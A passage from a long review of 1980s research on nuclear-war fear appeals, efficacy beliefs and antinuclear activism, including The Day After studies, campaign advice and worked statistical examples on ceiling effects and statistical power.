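while everyone is still a point less confident than they were a fortnight earlier. Fiske would then be right that the film had no impact on efficacy, and Schofield and Pavelchak would be right that efficacy fell. This fits their finding that many effects occurred in the whole sample. It also fits Fiske's view that the film made nuclear war more salient mainly through what she calls "overall media hoopla". But it can't be the full explanation, because she did report other changes that viewers and non-viewers shared, such as greater hopelessness.

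Timing probably contributed too. Crossen and colleagues ran nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film, and Fiske lists their work among the studies that found no change in policy preferences. Their design is good at isolating the effect of the film itself but bad at detecting the effect of the preceding weeks, because people who answered the telephone just before the film had already lived through the publicity. If the publicity lowered efficacy, most of the fall would have come before the first call. Schofield and Pavelchak took their first measurement two weeks earlier and could have caught more of it. Other researchers measured too late. According to Fiske, the rise in salience faded after several weeks, and some of the studies in her review measured attitudes months afterwards.

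The questions may also have differed. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about people's own political actions in helping to prevent nuclear war. Many studies of the period used items from general scales of political efficacy, such as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does", which Schatz quotes. Watching The Day After could easily affect whether someone believes she can help to prevent nuclear war, but it has no obvious bearing on whether she thinks the government listens to people like her. By Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, a change should therefore appear in answers to the specific question rather than the general one. This explanation is partly guesswork, however, because Fiske's phrase about efficacy "regarding war and peace issues" sounds much closer to the specific question.

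Fiske's theory of the film's effect fits the fall in efficacy better than her summary does. She argued that making an issue salient pushes people further in the direction they already lean. People's images of nuclear war were already bleak, and those images became bleaker. By her account, most people also believed that they could do nothing about nuclear war. If salience strengthens that belief too, average efficacy should fall, though it might rise among the few who were confident to begin with.

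Schofield and Pavelchak's result is credible, but it rests on one household survey, and other researchers apparently didn't find it. Telling campaigners that frightening films generally lower efficacy would therefore be unwise.

### What people did afterwards

Intentions rose, but the film did not prompt large numbers of letters or calls to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. The toll-free antinuclear number, Physicians for Social Responsibility and other groups did hear from people, most of whom wanted information.

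This fits the tetanus experiment, in which students needed a specific plan as well as some fear before they got the shot. Viewers did the specific, easy thing they were offered, but did not work out for themselves which member of Congress to write to and what to say. Nobody tested the broadcast without the toll-free number, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Other work by the same two researchers shows why intentions and actions need separate treatment. Fiske cites their 1984 conference paper for a substantial correlation between political efficacy and intention. Schatz reports that their 1985 conference paper found no significant relationship between nuclear efficacy and antinuclear activism. The two papers used different measures, and a non-significant result can come from a small sample, but efficacy would seem much more important to someone who knew only the 1984 result.

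### Wolf, Gregory and Stephan

None of this research tested protection motivation theory as a whole. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan did in "Protection motivation theory: Prediction of intentions to engage in anti-nuclear war behaviors" (*Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, 1986). Its findings come closest to the common summary of the nuclear research, which is that efficacy predicted intentions better than severity did.

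Fiske, who had the paper before it was published, reports two results. The combination of high severity and high likelihood was "a good predictor of intent" to become involved in antinuclear activity. So was the combination of a sense of personal political capability and a belief that political action works. In Rogers's terms, the first pair makes up the threat appraisal, except for the rewards of doing nothing. The second pair is self-efficacy and response efficacy, which Maddux and Rogers had separated in their essays for smokers.

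Fiske also lists the paper among the studies that found no effect of *The Day After* on policy preferences, so Wolf, Gregory and Stephan evidently collected data about the film. Her review does not describe their sample, questions or statistical analysis. She calls the correlation between political efficacy and intention "substantial by social science standards" but gives no figure for it or for the threat beliefs.

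Fiske reports that threat beliefs and efficacy beliefs both predicted intentions, but without the coefficients, the study can't support the claim that efficacy mattered more than severity. The words "good" and "substantial" don't establish a ranking. Two coefficients wouldn't be enough by themselves either. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with true values from about 0.34 to 0.63, so if the other belief had an observed correlation of 0.40, its true correlation might be just as strong. We would also need to know how strongly the two beliefs are correlated with each other, because people who find nuclear war especially terrible may also be the ones who think that protest works.

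Another difficulty is that a researcher can truthfully report that a combination of severity and likelihood predicts intention even when severity contributes nothing to the prediction. Suppose everybody in a sample rates the severity of nuclear war at 10 out of 10, and three people rate its likelihood at 2, 5 and 8. Adding the two ratings gives 12, 15 and 18, and multiplying them gives 20, 50 and 80. In both cases the combined scores are spaced in the same proportions as the likelihood ratings, so they correlate with intention exactly as strongly as likelihood alone does.

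The same could happen with efficacy. If nearly all respondents believe they can sign a petition, a score that combines this belief with the belief that petitions work will mostly measure the second belief. To find out which belief is responsible, a researcher has to enter each one separately and then check whether their product improves the prediction. Fiske doesn't say whether Wolf, Gregory and Stephan did this.

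Americans varied widely in how likely they thought nuclear war was. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about a quarter thought nuclear war within ten years was very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. If views of its severity varied much less, likelihood may account for most of the variation in the first combination.

### When everyone expects the worst

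In the nuclear studies, as among Maddux and Rogers's smokers, severity may have predicted little because nearly everyone rated it high. A standard formula can be used to estimate how much this ceiling effect weakens a correlation.

Let *r* be the correlation between severity and intention among people whose severity ratings vary fully. If both variables are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, each has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. A person's intention is then *r* times her severity rating, plus a remainder that depends on everything else. The part due to severity has a variance of *r*², which leaves 1 − *r*² for the remainder.

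Now take a group whose severity ratings are bunched together, and let *u* be the spread in this group divided by the full spread. Severity still affects intention just as strongly for each person, and everything else varies as much as before. But the part of intention due to severity now has a variance of only *u*²*r*². The total variance of intention is therefore 1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*², and the correlation in the bunched group is

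r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If *r* is 0.5 and the group has a quarter of the full spread, then

r′ = (0.25 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.0625 × 0.25) = 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 0.14.

A fairly strong relationship has almost disappeared, even though severity affects each person's intention as much as before. The next table shows the same calculation for other amounts of bunching.

| Spread of severity ratings, as a share of the full spread | Observed correlation with intention, if the full correlation is 0.50 |
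|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.06 |

Suppose efficacy has a weaker relationship with intention, 0.35, but efficacy ratings keep their full spread. Efficacy becomes the better predictor once the spread of severity ratings shrinks by a little over a third. A researcher could then correctly report that efficacy predicted intentions better than severity in that sample, but a campaigner would be wrong to conclude that severity hardly matters.

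The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and describes a group whose members hold similar beliefs. A questionnaire can also produce a ceiling when people's beliefs differ. One respondent may expect a nuclear war to kill half the country, and another may expect it to end human life. On a scale from "not serious" to "extremely serious", both will choose the last option. Better questions would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help where people really agreed.

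The ceiling in the nuclear studies was probably less complete than people sometimes assume. About 70 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. On a yes-or-no question, a 70–30 split has about 92 percent of the spread of an even split, so the loss would be small. The spread would fall to about 44 percent of that of an even split only if 95 percent gave the same answer. Perceived severity also varied in Darland's study, where activists scored higher on it than nonactivists.

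*The Day After* provides the most direct evidence that opinions about severity had not reached their limit. After the broadcast, people were considerably more pessimistic about how many would survive, whether society would fall into chaos and whether anyone could rebuild the country, so their answers had not already been at the bottom of the scale. In November 1983, answers to detailed questions about what would follow a war could still vary, even if answers to a single question about whether nuclear war would be terrible could not. If researchers measured severity after the film, though, they may have found less variation than they would have a month earlier.

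Many efficacy ratings should also have bunched, but near the bottom of the scale, because by Fiske's account most people believed they could do nothing about nuclear war. This would shrink efficacy's correlations in the same way. To tell whether the bunching favored efficacy or severity in Wolf, Gregory and Stephan's data, a reader would need the spread of each measure as well as the coefficients.

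## Experiments that varied the message, and advice to campaigners (1986–1989)

Campaigners had to decide what to tell audiences long before psychologists agreed about *The Day After*. Many antinuclear speakers gave a talk that insiders called the "bombing run", which described what a small nuclear warhead would do if it exploded where the audience was sitting. Helen Caldicott, the Australian pediatrician who revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, was the best known of these speakers, and thousands of activists traced their start in the movement to one of her speeches. In January 1986 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Sandman and Valenti's *Scared stiff – or scared into action*, which advised campaigners to stop giving the talk.

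### The case against the "bombing run"

Some of the evidence came from inside the movement. Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said in 1984 that the talk was no longer useful, because a listener had interrupted a speaker with "We know all that, but what can we do?" Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling more depressed and powerless.

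Sandman and Valenti explained such reactions with Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. They ruled out apathy because polls showed that Americans knew how dire the threat was, and paralyzing terror because inactive adults admitted to little fear. They concluded that these adults must be working at not caring, and that more horror would only make them work harder at it.

This leaves out Fiske's preferred explanation, that people were fairly calm and saw nothing useful to do. The listener who interrupted the speech fits her explanation better than numbing, because that listener had plainly taken in the threat and wanted to hear about a response. Numbing is also hard to test in this form, because anyone who denies being afraid is counted as numb, so either answer fits.

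Sandman and Valenti acknowledged that experiments on fear appeals gave their view little support. They read two reviews, one by Boster and Mongeau, as showing that more frightening messages are more persuasive on average. They answered that those experiments had mostly tested people who began with little fear, such as students hearing about seat belts. Graphic pictures of house fires may sell smoke alarms, but they don't help someone whose house is already burning. Hardly anyone had tried strong fear appeals on people who were already very afraid, partly for ethical reasons. The closest evidence came from a series of studies in which strong appeals worked best on calm audiences, while milder ones worked as well, and sometimes better, on anxious ones.

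That is a fair reason to doubt that the seat-belt studies apply to nuclear war, but it isn't evidence that the talks did harm. Sandman and Valenti called it a "wager" that the talks revived committed activists, startled apathetic people into paying attention and made numb people more numb. Even if they were right, whether a given talk did more good than harm would depend on how many of each kind of person were in the audience.

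### Anger, love, hope and action

Sandman and Valenti wanted campaigners to appeal to anger, love, hope and action instead. They based the case for anger on a study of peace activists in the early 1960s by Jerome Frank and Earl Nash, who found that the activists' most characteristic emotions were fear and anger. They based the case for love on an experiment from the same period about community fallout shelters, in which strong fear appeals worked better when they threatened the listener's family than when they threatened the listener. The experiment is odd evidence to cite against fear, since the more successful message was itself a strong fear appeal.

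The evidence for hope was better. Stephen Sutton's 1982 review of fear appeals had found that people were more inclined to act on solutions they thought effective, regardless of how frightened they were. But Sandman and Valenti used "hope" to cover optimism, a sense of personal control, confidence in the proposed solution, moral responsibility and a vision of a world without nuclear weapons. Protection motivation theory treats some of these as separate beliefs and leaves out the others. If a hopeful talk brought in recruits, a campaigner wouldn't know which of the five had persuaded them.

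Action came last in the list, but they expected it to start the process. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people who have just done something look for information and attitudes that justify it. Similarly, people who circulate petitions had noticed that passers-by are more likely to read the leaflet after they sign than before. Campaigners should therefore offer newcomers a first step that is easy, public and feels effective, followed by intermediate steps, so that nobody has to choose between a heavy commitment and dropping out. If this is right, efficacy and activism were correlated in the surveys partly because acting made people feel effective.

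Other psychologists gave similar advice from different starting points. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, traced inaction to a sense that individual action does not matter, which they said can also keep people from recognizing real threats. For example, a farmer who can't bring in the harvest early has no reason to learn which storm warnings are reliable. They concluded that education about the nuclear threat was unlikely to be effective without efforts to build a sense of personal efficacy. Fiske likewise thought that efficacy and salience, which distinguished activists from other people, might help to persuade those who were inactive.

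Sandman and Valenti cited no experiment that compared a frightening nuclear talk with a hopeful one, though researchers on other subjects had already shown how to run one. In *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Chu (1966) had 1,204 school children hear talks about roundworms that differed in how much harm the worms did, how likely infection was and how well a drug worked. More children wanted the drug when the talk described greater harm, a likelier infection or a more effective drug. Because Chu varied efficacy himself, the children's existing confidence or their active friends can't explain the effect of efficacy. It is harder to vary efficacy honestly in a talk about nuclear war, because nobody knew how well letters to Congress worked.

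### A petition the students did not recognize

Fox and Schofield (1989), in *Issue Salience, Perceived Efficacy and Perceived Risk*, took a step toward such an experiment. In two sessions with 111 students, they manipulated the salience of nuclear war (how present it was in the students' minds) and the students' sense of personal risk. They measured efficacy with questions but did not try to change it. Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000), in *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*, also relied on a questionnaire.

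Fox and Schofield then used a questionnaire to measure the students' intentions to act against nuclear war, and also looked at their responses to a petition that they did not recognize as part of the study. The disguise matters because students who know that a psychologist is studying nuclear war may give the answers they think she wants. They have less reason to do so if they think the petition is unrelated to her.

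| | What the experimenters did | Stated intentions | Signing the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Manipulated it | Raised them | Raised it |
| Personal risk | Manipulated it | Affected them | No effect found |
| Efficacy | Measured it | No overall relation | More efficacy went with signing |

Fox and Schofield's result, in the bottom row, does not fit the usual summary of the nuclear studies, which is that efficacy predicts intentions. They found that efficacy was related to signing (fourth column) but not to intentions (third column). Wolf, Gregory and Stephan had found three years earlier that efficacy beliefs did predict intentions, so the relation depends at least on the sample and the questions. A campaigner might well prefer Fox and Schofield's result, since a signature is more useful than a plan to sign. But a student who already belonged to a peace group might both feel effective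 and sign, and nobody knows whether raising another student's sense of efficacy would have produced another signature.

The kind of efficacy also mattered. Schatz reports that Fox and Schofield found no correlation between general political efficacy and antinuclear activism, but that nuclear efficacy was significantly associated with students' later signing of a petition for bilateral disarmament. (He credits the second result to "Lee and Schofield", but his reference list contains only Fox and Schofield's paper, so he evidently means the same study.) Because the signing came later, it can't have produced the belief. This is an advantage over the surveys that asked people about their beliefs after years of activism.

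Salience is the only factor in the table that affected both outcomes, and it is not part of protection motivation theory. The result fits Fiske's view that salience moves people further in the direction they already lean, since most Americans already favored a mutual freeze.

This finding also complicates any test of an efficacy message. A talk on how citizens can prevent nuclear war also reminds listeners of nuclear war. If they then sign more petitions than people who heard no talk, the reminder alone may explain the difference. The experimenter needs a comparison group that hears an equally long talk on nuclear war without the part about what citizens can do.

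### How large an effect 111 people can reveal

Personal risk changed intentions but apparently not signing. What can be concluded from this depends on the experiment's power, which is the probability that it would detect an effect on signing if there was one. Power depends on how many people took part and how large the true effect is.

Suppose the experimenters split 111 students into groups of 55 and 56 and compare their average intentions. They express the difference in standard deviations. Even if the messages do nothing, the two averages will differ somewhat by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is

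√(1/55 + 1/56) ≈ 0.19.

By convention, researchers count a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one so large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. The observed difference must then exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.37. If the true difference were exactly 0.37, the observed one would fall below the line half the time. To pass it 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

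(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

That is a difference of a little over one point on a ten-point intention scale with a standard deviation of 2. The next table gives the chance of detecting other differences with the same 111 people.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

The same calculation can be done for a petition, using percentages. If half the students in one group sign, about three-quarters of the other group must sign for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the personal-risk message had raised signing from 50 to 60 percent, an organizer would value the increase, but an experiment of this size would miss it about four times in five. So Fox and Schofield's result doesn't show that personal risk leaves behavior unchanged.

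The finding of no relation between efficacy and intentions has the same weakness, but less severely. With 111 people, a true correlation of about 0.26 has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. If the observed correlation was exactly zero, the data would be compatible with true values up to about 0.19. A weak relation is therefore quite possible, though a strong one is unlikely.

Efficacy's two results may also differ less than they seem to. If efficacy had correlated with signing at 0.25 and with intentions at 0.12 (invented numbers), only the correlation with signing would be significant in a sample of 111. But the plausible range would be about 0.07 to 0.42 for signing and −0.07 to 0.30 for intentions. These ranges mostly overlap, so efficacy might have been related equally strongly to both.

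Low power also makes the positive findings likely to be exaggerated. When two halves of this sample are compared, a difference must exceed 0.37 standard deviations to be significant. If salience really raised intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result would have overstated the effect by at least 85 percent. The salience effect is probably real, since it appeared in both outcomes, but campaigners should expect it to be smaller than it looked.

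Fox and Schofield's sample was ordinary for its time. Psychologists have since tried to improve statistical power by calculating the necessary sample size beforehand and by combining samples, as Kause and colleagues describe. Chu's roundworm study had a larger sample of 1,204 children. Splitting them into two equal groups would give 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The smallest detectable difference would be larger if whole classes heard the talks together, because classmates tend to resemble each other.

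### Fear among men and women

McClenney and Neiss (1989) did vary efficacy, in the second of their three studies. They gave people a message meant to arouse fear, a message meant to enhance efficacy, or plain information, and recorded what people remembered, what they intended to do and what they did about nuclear arms control. The three studies also make up *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, the University of Connecticut thesis whose film study found that watching *The Day After* had no effect. The abstracts of the article and the thesis give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects.

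Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received information or the efficacy message, while women who received it were more likely to act. Neither abstract reports that the efficacy message worked better than plain information for either sex. If it didn't, that would be discouraging for those advising campaigners to build efficacy, though the message may not have made people feel effective.

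If the sex difference is real, it could explain why other researchers found no effect of fear. Suppose that 30 percent of people act after reading plain information, and that a frightening message lowers this to 20 percent among men and raises it to 40 percent among women. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate would stay at 30 percent, and a researcher who ignored sex would conclude that fear had no effect. The result would also depend on the proportion of women in the sample. Schatz recruited 112 men and 276 women from psychology classes, and with that mix the same message would raise the overall rate from 30 to about 34 percent.

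McClenney and Neiss attributed the difference to how boys learn to respond to fear, and called the result the "macho" response. Presumably a man who has learned that he shouldn't be afraid dismisses a frightening message and then has no reason to act. In Leventhal's terms, he controls his fear but not the danger.

Some survey evidence is consistent with this. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* compared 288 students from the United States, Britain and Sweden, 48 percent of them men. Women reported more fear and concern about nuclear war than men, and less denial. But the survey found no evidence of nuclear denial in any of the three national samples, so the men's denial was still low, though higher than the women's. An existing difference between men and women also doesn't show how either group reacts to a message.

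The same survey suggests a competing explanation, because women also expressed less support for nuclear weapons. If the men in McClenney and Neiss's experiment already liked nuclear weapons more, a frightening message in favor of arms control may have irritated them as propaganda. They would then have acted less because they disagreed with the message, and masculinity would explain little of the result. Fiske's account of salience predicts a similar result, because thinking about the issue should push supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons further apart.

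A researcher could test these explanations against each other. If the macho account is right, the frightening message should raise denial among men, and the men whose denial rises most should act least. The effect should be strongest among men who most believe that a man shouldn't show fear, and it should also appear with threats on which the sexes agree politically, such as tetanus. If the disagreement account is right, the difference between men and women should mostly disappear among people with the same views on nuclear weapons. McClenney and Neiss found that people who showed less denial were more likely to act, but this doesn't establish that the message changed anyone's denial, or that it did so only in men.

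Chance could also explain the sex difference, because detecting an interaction takes a far larger sample than detecting a main effect. If 111 people are again the sample, and are divided equally into men and women who receive fear or information, each of the four groups has about 28 people. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, the difference between fear's effect on women and its effect on men must be about 1.06 standard deviations, twice the difference needed when comparing two halves of the sample. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 500 people. Without the study's sample size, the sex difference is best treated as a finding to replicate, and it doesn't yet justify writing separate campaign leaflets for men and women.

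### From intentions to signatures

In their third study, McClenney and Neiss examined how attitudes lead to action. They applied structural modeling to the data from the experiment, so this study isn't independent evidence. The results supported Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's 1975 model, in which attitudes affect behavior through intentions. According to the model, people who dislike the arms race form a plan to do something about it, and the plan leads them to act. In the experiment, people who stated an intention to act were more likely to do so.

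In the thesis version, a sense of power over political events directly affected intentions, though this may not have been an effect of efficacy alone. Schatz points out that the "Power" scale in a 1985 manuscript by McClenney and a co-author combined nuclear efficacy with a feeling of responsibility for reducing the risk of war. If the thesis used the same scale, people with strong intentions may have thought they ought to act, whether or not they thought it would help.

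Fishbein and Ajzen's model also makes a prediction about Fox and Schofield's petition. If efficacy affects signing only through intentions, its correlation with signing should equal its correlation with intentions multiplied by the correlation between intentions and signing. For instance, if efficacy correlates with intentions at 0.2, and intentions correlate with signing at 0.5, then efficacy should correlate with signing at only

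0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Multiplying by a number below 1 makes a correlation smaller, so efficacy should correlate more strongly with intentions than with signing. Fox and Schofield found the reverse. Sampling error could explain this, or the questionnaire may have asked about harder actions than signing. Students may also sign petitions without having planned to, deciding whether it seems worthwhile only when someone asks them.

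The findings on personal risk are consistent with the model. If the risk message raised intentions by 0.4 standard deviations and half of that carried over into signing, the effect on signing would be about 0.2 standard deviations. A study of 111 students would detect an effect that small only 18 percent of the time.

Findings about behavior also depend heavily on which actions researchers offer people. Hine and Gifford (1991), in *Fear Appeals, Individual Differences, and Environmental Concern*, assigned 104 college students to either a strong antipollution message, consisting of an editorial and slides, or a control condition. They then gave the students a chance to donate money, volunteer time and sign a petition. The message increased the students' stated willingness to act and the money they gave, but not the time they volunteered. Nearly every student signed the petition, so the signatures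 revealed little about the message's effect.

The gap may be wider for nuclear war than for pollution. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment to explain why people acted on their attitudes toward the environment but not on their attitudes toward the arms race. Someone who worries about pollution can sort her own rubbish today, but someone who worries about missiles usually has to write to a politician, go to meetings or join an organization. That takes time, which Hine and Gifford's message did not persuade students to give.

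## Which kind of efficacy goes with action (1987–2000)

By the end of the 1980s, some studies had found that efficacy went with antinuclear action and others had not, partly because their questionnaires measured different things. Some measured whether people believed they controlled their own lives. Others measured whether people believed that politicians listened to them, that citizens could reduce the risk of nuclear war, or that one particular tactic, such as a petition, was worth the effort. Anspach and Draguljic (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, define efficacy broadly enough to cover all four beliefs, as "the sense that one has influence over events and circumstances". Kause and colleagues borrow the name "toothbrush problem" for this habit, in which separate groups of psychologists study the same thing with their own theories, methods and labels.

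### Control over what?

A person can feel capable in general but powerless about nuclear weapons. In *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, Thompson (1992) compared Canadian soldiers with university students. The soldiers reported less control over "the system" than the students did. This 1991 study repeated an earlier one, in which soldiers had also reported less personal control over nuclear matters. Thompson had expected them to report more, partly because people see men in uniform as powerful. He suggested that soldiers learn to survive a nuclear attack but also learn to follow orders. A soldier may therefore feel sure that he could survive a nuclear war but believe that other people will decide whether one happens.

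Thompson used a scale that Erdahl and Rounds had built for nuclear issues. It measures separately whether people think that they, powerful others or chance determine nuclear policy and nuclear war. A special scale seemed necessary because general locus of control had been largely unrelated to people's beliefs about nuclear war. In *Examination of psychological variables related to nuclear attitudes and nuclear activism*, general locus of control wasn't even significantly correlated with a sense of power.

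Political efficacy is closer to activism than control over life is, and nuclear efficacy is closer still. By the principle of compatibility, nuclear efficacy should therefore do better. Schatz went through the earlier studies of antinuclear action to see whether it did. His tally comes to this, with some studies in both columns:

| Relation with antinuclear action | Political efficacy | Nuclear efficacy |
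|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 studies | 5 studies |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The tally hardly supports compatibility, although Schatz thought it generally did. The two proportions are nearly equal, at three studies out of five (60 percent) and five out of eight (about 63 percent). Counting studies also ignores their size and the strength of the relation each found. Tyler and McGraw, and Fox and Schofield, provided better evidence by measuring both beliefs in the same people, but neither pair tested whether the advantage of nuclear efficacy could be due to chance.

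### "I can" and "it is possible"

Schatz set out to run that test, and he thought that efficacy questionnaires also mixed up personal and impersonal beliefs. Someone may believe that lobbying changes policy without believing that her own lobbying would. Martin Fishbein had found a similar difference among smokers, whose beliefs about "my smoking" predicted their intentions better than their beliefs about smoking in general. Schatz also separated statements about influence in general from statements that named an action, such as signing a petition.

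His categories don't exactly match those of protection motivation theory. The first four statements below come from his questionnaires, and the last is an invented example of what they left out.

| Statement | Kind of belief | Closest term in Rogers's theory |
|---|---|---|
| "It is possible to influence the government" | Political, impersonal | None, since it mentions no danger |
| "I can have an impact on the political system" | Political, personal | None, for the same reason |
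| "Signing petitions can help to reduce the threat of nuclear war" | Nuclear, impersonal | Response efficacy |
| "By signing petitions, I can help to reduce the threat of nuclear war" | Nuclear, personal | Response efficacy of one's own action |
| I would know how to start a petition | Ability to act | Self-efficacy |

The fourth statement measures personal response efficacy rather than self-efficacy, even though it contains the word "I". A student with high self-efficacy, who can easily sign his name, may still disagree with it because he thinks one more signature is useless. Much of what the nuclear literature calls personal efficacy is therefore a belief about results, and we can learn little from it about whether people felt able to act.

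One survey, *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, did measure something close to self-efficacy. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr found that perceived skill distinguished environmental activists, but not peace activists, from inactive people. This would make sense if nearly everybody knows how to write a letter about missiles and mainly doubts whether anyone in Washington will care.

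For his main study, Schatz gave questionnaires to 390 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts. A third answered questions about activism against nuclear war, a third about the environment and a third about the university's budget crisis. Each student saw either political or issue-specific efficacy statements, in either the personal or the impersonal wording. Five statements concerned influence in general, and sixteen each named an action. The students also reported how often they had taken each action in the past six months, so each of the sixteen statements had a matching behavior question.

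Schatz then tested whether nuclear efficacy was more closely related to antinuclear activism than political efficacy was. The table lists his F statistics, which compare the observed difference with what chance would produce. With this many students, an F above about 3.9 is significant.

| Advantage of nuclear over political efficacy | Influence in general | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| All students who answered about nuclear war | 2.88 | 7.42 |
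| Personal wording only | 8.75 | 12.19 |
| Impersonal wording only | No difference | No difference |

The belief that "it is possible" to reduce the threat of nuclear war predicted students' action no better than the belief that it is possible to influence the government. A statement about nuclear war was a better predictor only when it was also about the student. Tyler and McGraw's "war preventability" scale could mean either "I can help to prevent a war" or "diplomats can prevent a war". This result suggests that the first is the better one to ask about, and that the second would do little to predict who will act.

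I-statements did not predict activism better on every issue. For the environment, the wording made no significant difference to how well efficacy predicted activism. For the university's budget, political efficacy predicted activism at least as well as efficacy about the budget itself. Schatz's explanation is that only politicians could fix a state university's budget, so a question about influencing the government was already specific enough. But private citizens can't dismantle missiles either, so it isn't clear why the results for nuclear war were different. In his results chapter, Schatz reports that impersonal beliefs predicted political activism in general better than personal ones did, but in his discussion chapter he reports the reverse.

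The nuclear comparison also rests on few people, with only 32 to 34 students for each combination of efficacy and wording. In a group of 32, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with true values from about 0.18 to 0.72. Hardly any of the students were activists. Their average antinuclear activism was 1.38 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("over 20 times"), lower than for the other two issues, so a handful of committed students could have produced much of the pattern. Schatz also did not hold age constant in the comparison. Age correlated with antinuclear activism at 0.57, perhaps because older students remembered a time when people talked more about nuclear war.

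### One person or a whole movement

Schatz deliberately wrote his personal statements about individuals. McKenzie-Mohr and Dyal had argued in 1988 that a focus on individuals was wrong for nuclear war. Hardly anyone expects to change superpower policy alone, so people who take part presumably do so because they think a group can succeed. If so, collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can bring about the result, should correlate more strongly with activism than individual efficacy does.

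Schatz saw no theoretical reason to expect this. He thought one could just as well predict the opposite, since someone who believes she can change nuclear policy alone must have an unusually strong sense of efficacy and should be unusually active.

The best data on which kind of efficacy goes with action came from Kanofsky's dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men. Schatz reports that individual efficacy correlated with antinuclear behavior at 0.31 and collective efficacy at 0.29, and that the two efficacy scales correlated with each other at 0.77.

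With correlations like these, a researcher gains almost nothing by measuring both beliefs. The share of the variation in behavior that two predictors explain together is

R² = (0.31² + 0.29² − 2 × 0.31 × 0.29 × 0.77) / (1 − 0.77²) ≈ 0.103.

Individual efficacy alone explains 0.31², or 0.096. Adding collective efficacy raises the share from 9.6 to 10.3 percent.

A sample of 116 is too small to show that the two theories did equally well. The true difference between the correlations could be anything from about 0.14 in favor of individual efficacy to about 0.10 in favor of collective efficacy. Schatz also noticed that people may not read the questions as intended. Someone who agrees that "I can have an impact on the political process" might be thinking of herself at a march with half a million others. His own statements have the same weakness, even though respondents were told to answer for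 themselves "personally". For example, "By signing petitions, I can help" describes a contribution to a joint effort, as signing a petition almost always is.

In the dissertation, Kanofsky also found that people with stronger efficacy beliefs, individual or collective, were more distressed about nuclear war on at least one measure. If efficacy beliefs mainly reassured people, those with stronger beliefs should have been calmer. Perhaps people who think a nuclear war can be prevented find it harder to stop thinking about one, or perhaps distressed people look for something that might work. Kanofsky advised caution about all the findings because of the sample and the political climate at the time.

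Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr's survey gave less support to collective efficacy. Tactical efficacy (the belief that particular tactics work), knowledge of the issue and social influences distinguished peace activists from inactive people, but perceived collective control did not. McKenzie-Mohr had helped to propose the idea, so this result can't be attributed to a researcher hoping to see it fail.

The result can be read in at least two ways. Belief in collective control might not matter. Or most people, active and inactive, might agree that citizens could stop the arms race if enough of them tried. The belief could then be necessary for action without distinguishing those who act, just as perceived severity would not distinguish them if everyone expected the worst. It is harder to believe that a particular tactic will work, and many people who think a mass movement could win also think a particular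 march is a waste of time.

Tactical efficacy doesn't always predict action either. In *Determinants of Responsible Environmental Behavior*, Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992) included it in a telephone survey of 142 Canadians and found no common set of factors that predicted responsible environmental behavior.

### Does a group's power give one person a reason to act?

An individual's effect on nuclear policy is tiny because many people share influence over the few who make the decisions. A letter is one of thousands that a congressional office receives, the member has one of 535 votes in Congress, and Congress doesn't control what Moscow does. *Correlates of Collective Behavioral Engagement* draws the usual conclusion about climate change, that people without special access to decision-makers can bring about change only through collective initiatives.

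But believing that a movement can succeed doesn't by itself give a person a reason to join it. The movement will succeed or fail whether or not she writes a letter, and if it succeeds, she will be just as safe having stayed at home. Economists call staying at home in this situation free riding, and a strong belief in the group's power may even encourage it.

Some invented numbers show when the argument for free riding works. Suppose that a million people write letters and that together they lower the chance of a nuclear war by one percentage point. One writer's equal share of the reduction is

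0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000001,

or one in a hundred million. If she cares only about her own survival, this is not worth a stamp. But suppose the war would kill 100 million people and she cares about them too. Her letter then saves, on average,

0.00000001 × 100,000,000 = 1 life.

That is a good use of half an hour. Her chance of making a difference is as small as before, but the stakes have grown by the same factor as the chance shrank.

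Her letter has the same average effect even if Congress ignores a movement until it reaches some critical size. Suppose that size is a million letters, and that she thinks any number of other letters from 500,001 to 1,500,000 is equally likely. The chance that the others fall exactly one short is one in a million, and if they do, her letter secures the whole reduction of 0.01. The average reduction from her letter is therefore again one in a hundred million. This estimate fails only if she knows that the movement is nowhere near the threshold or is already far past it.

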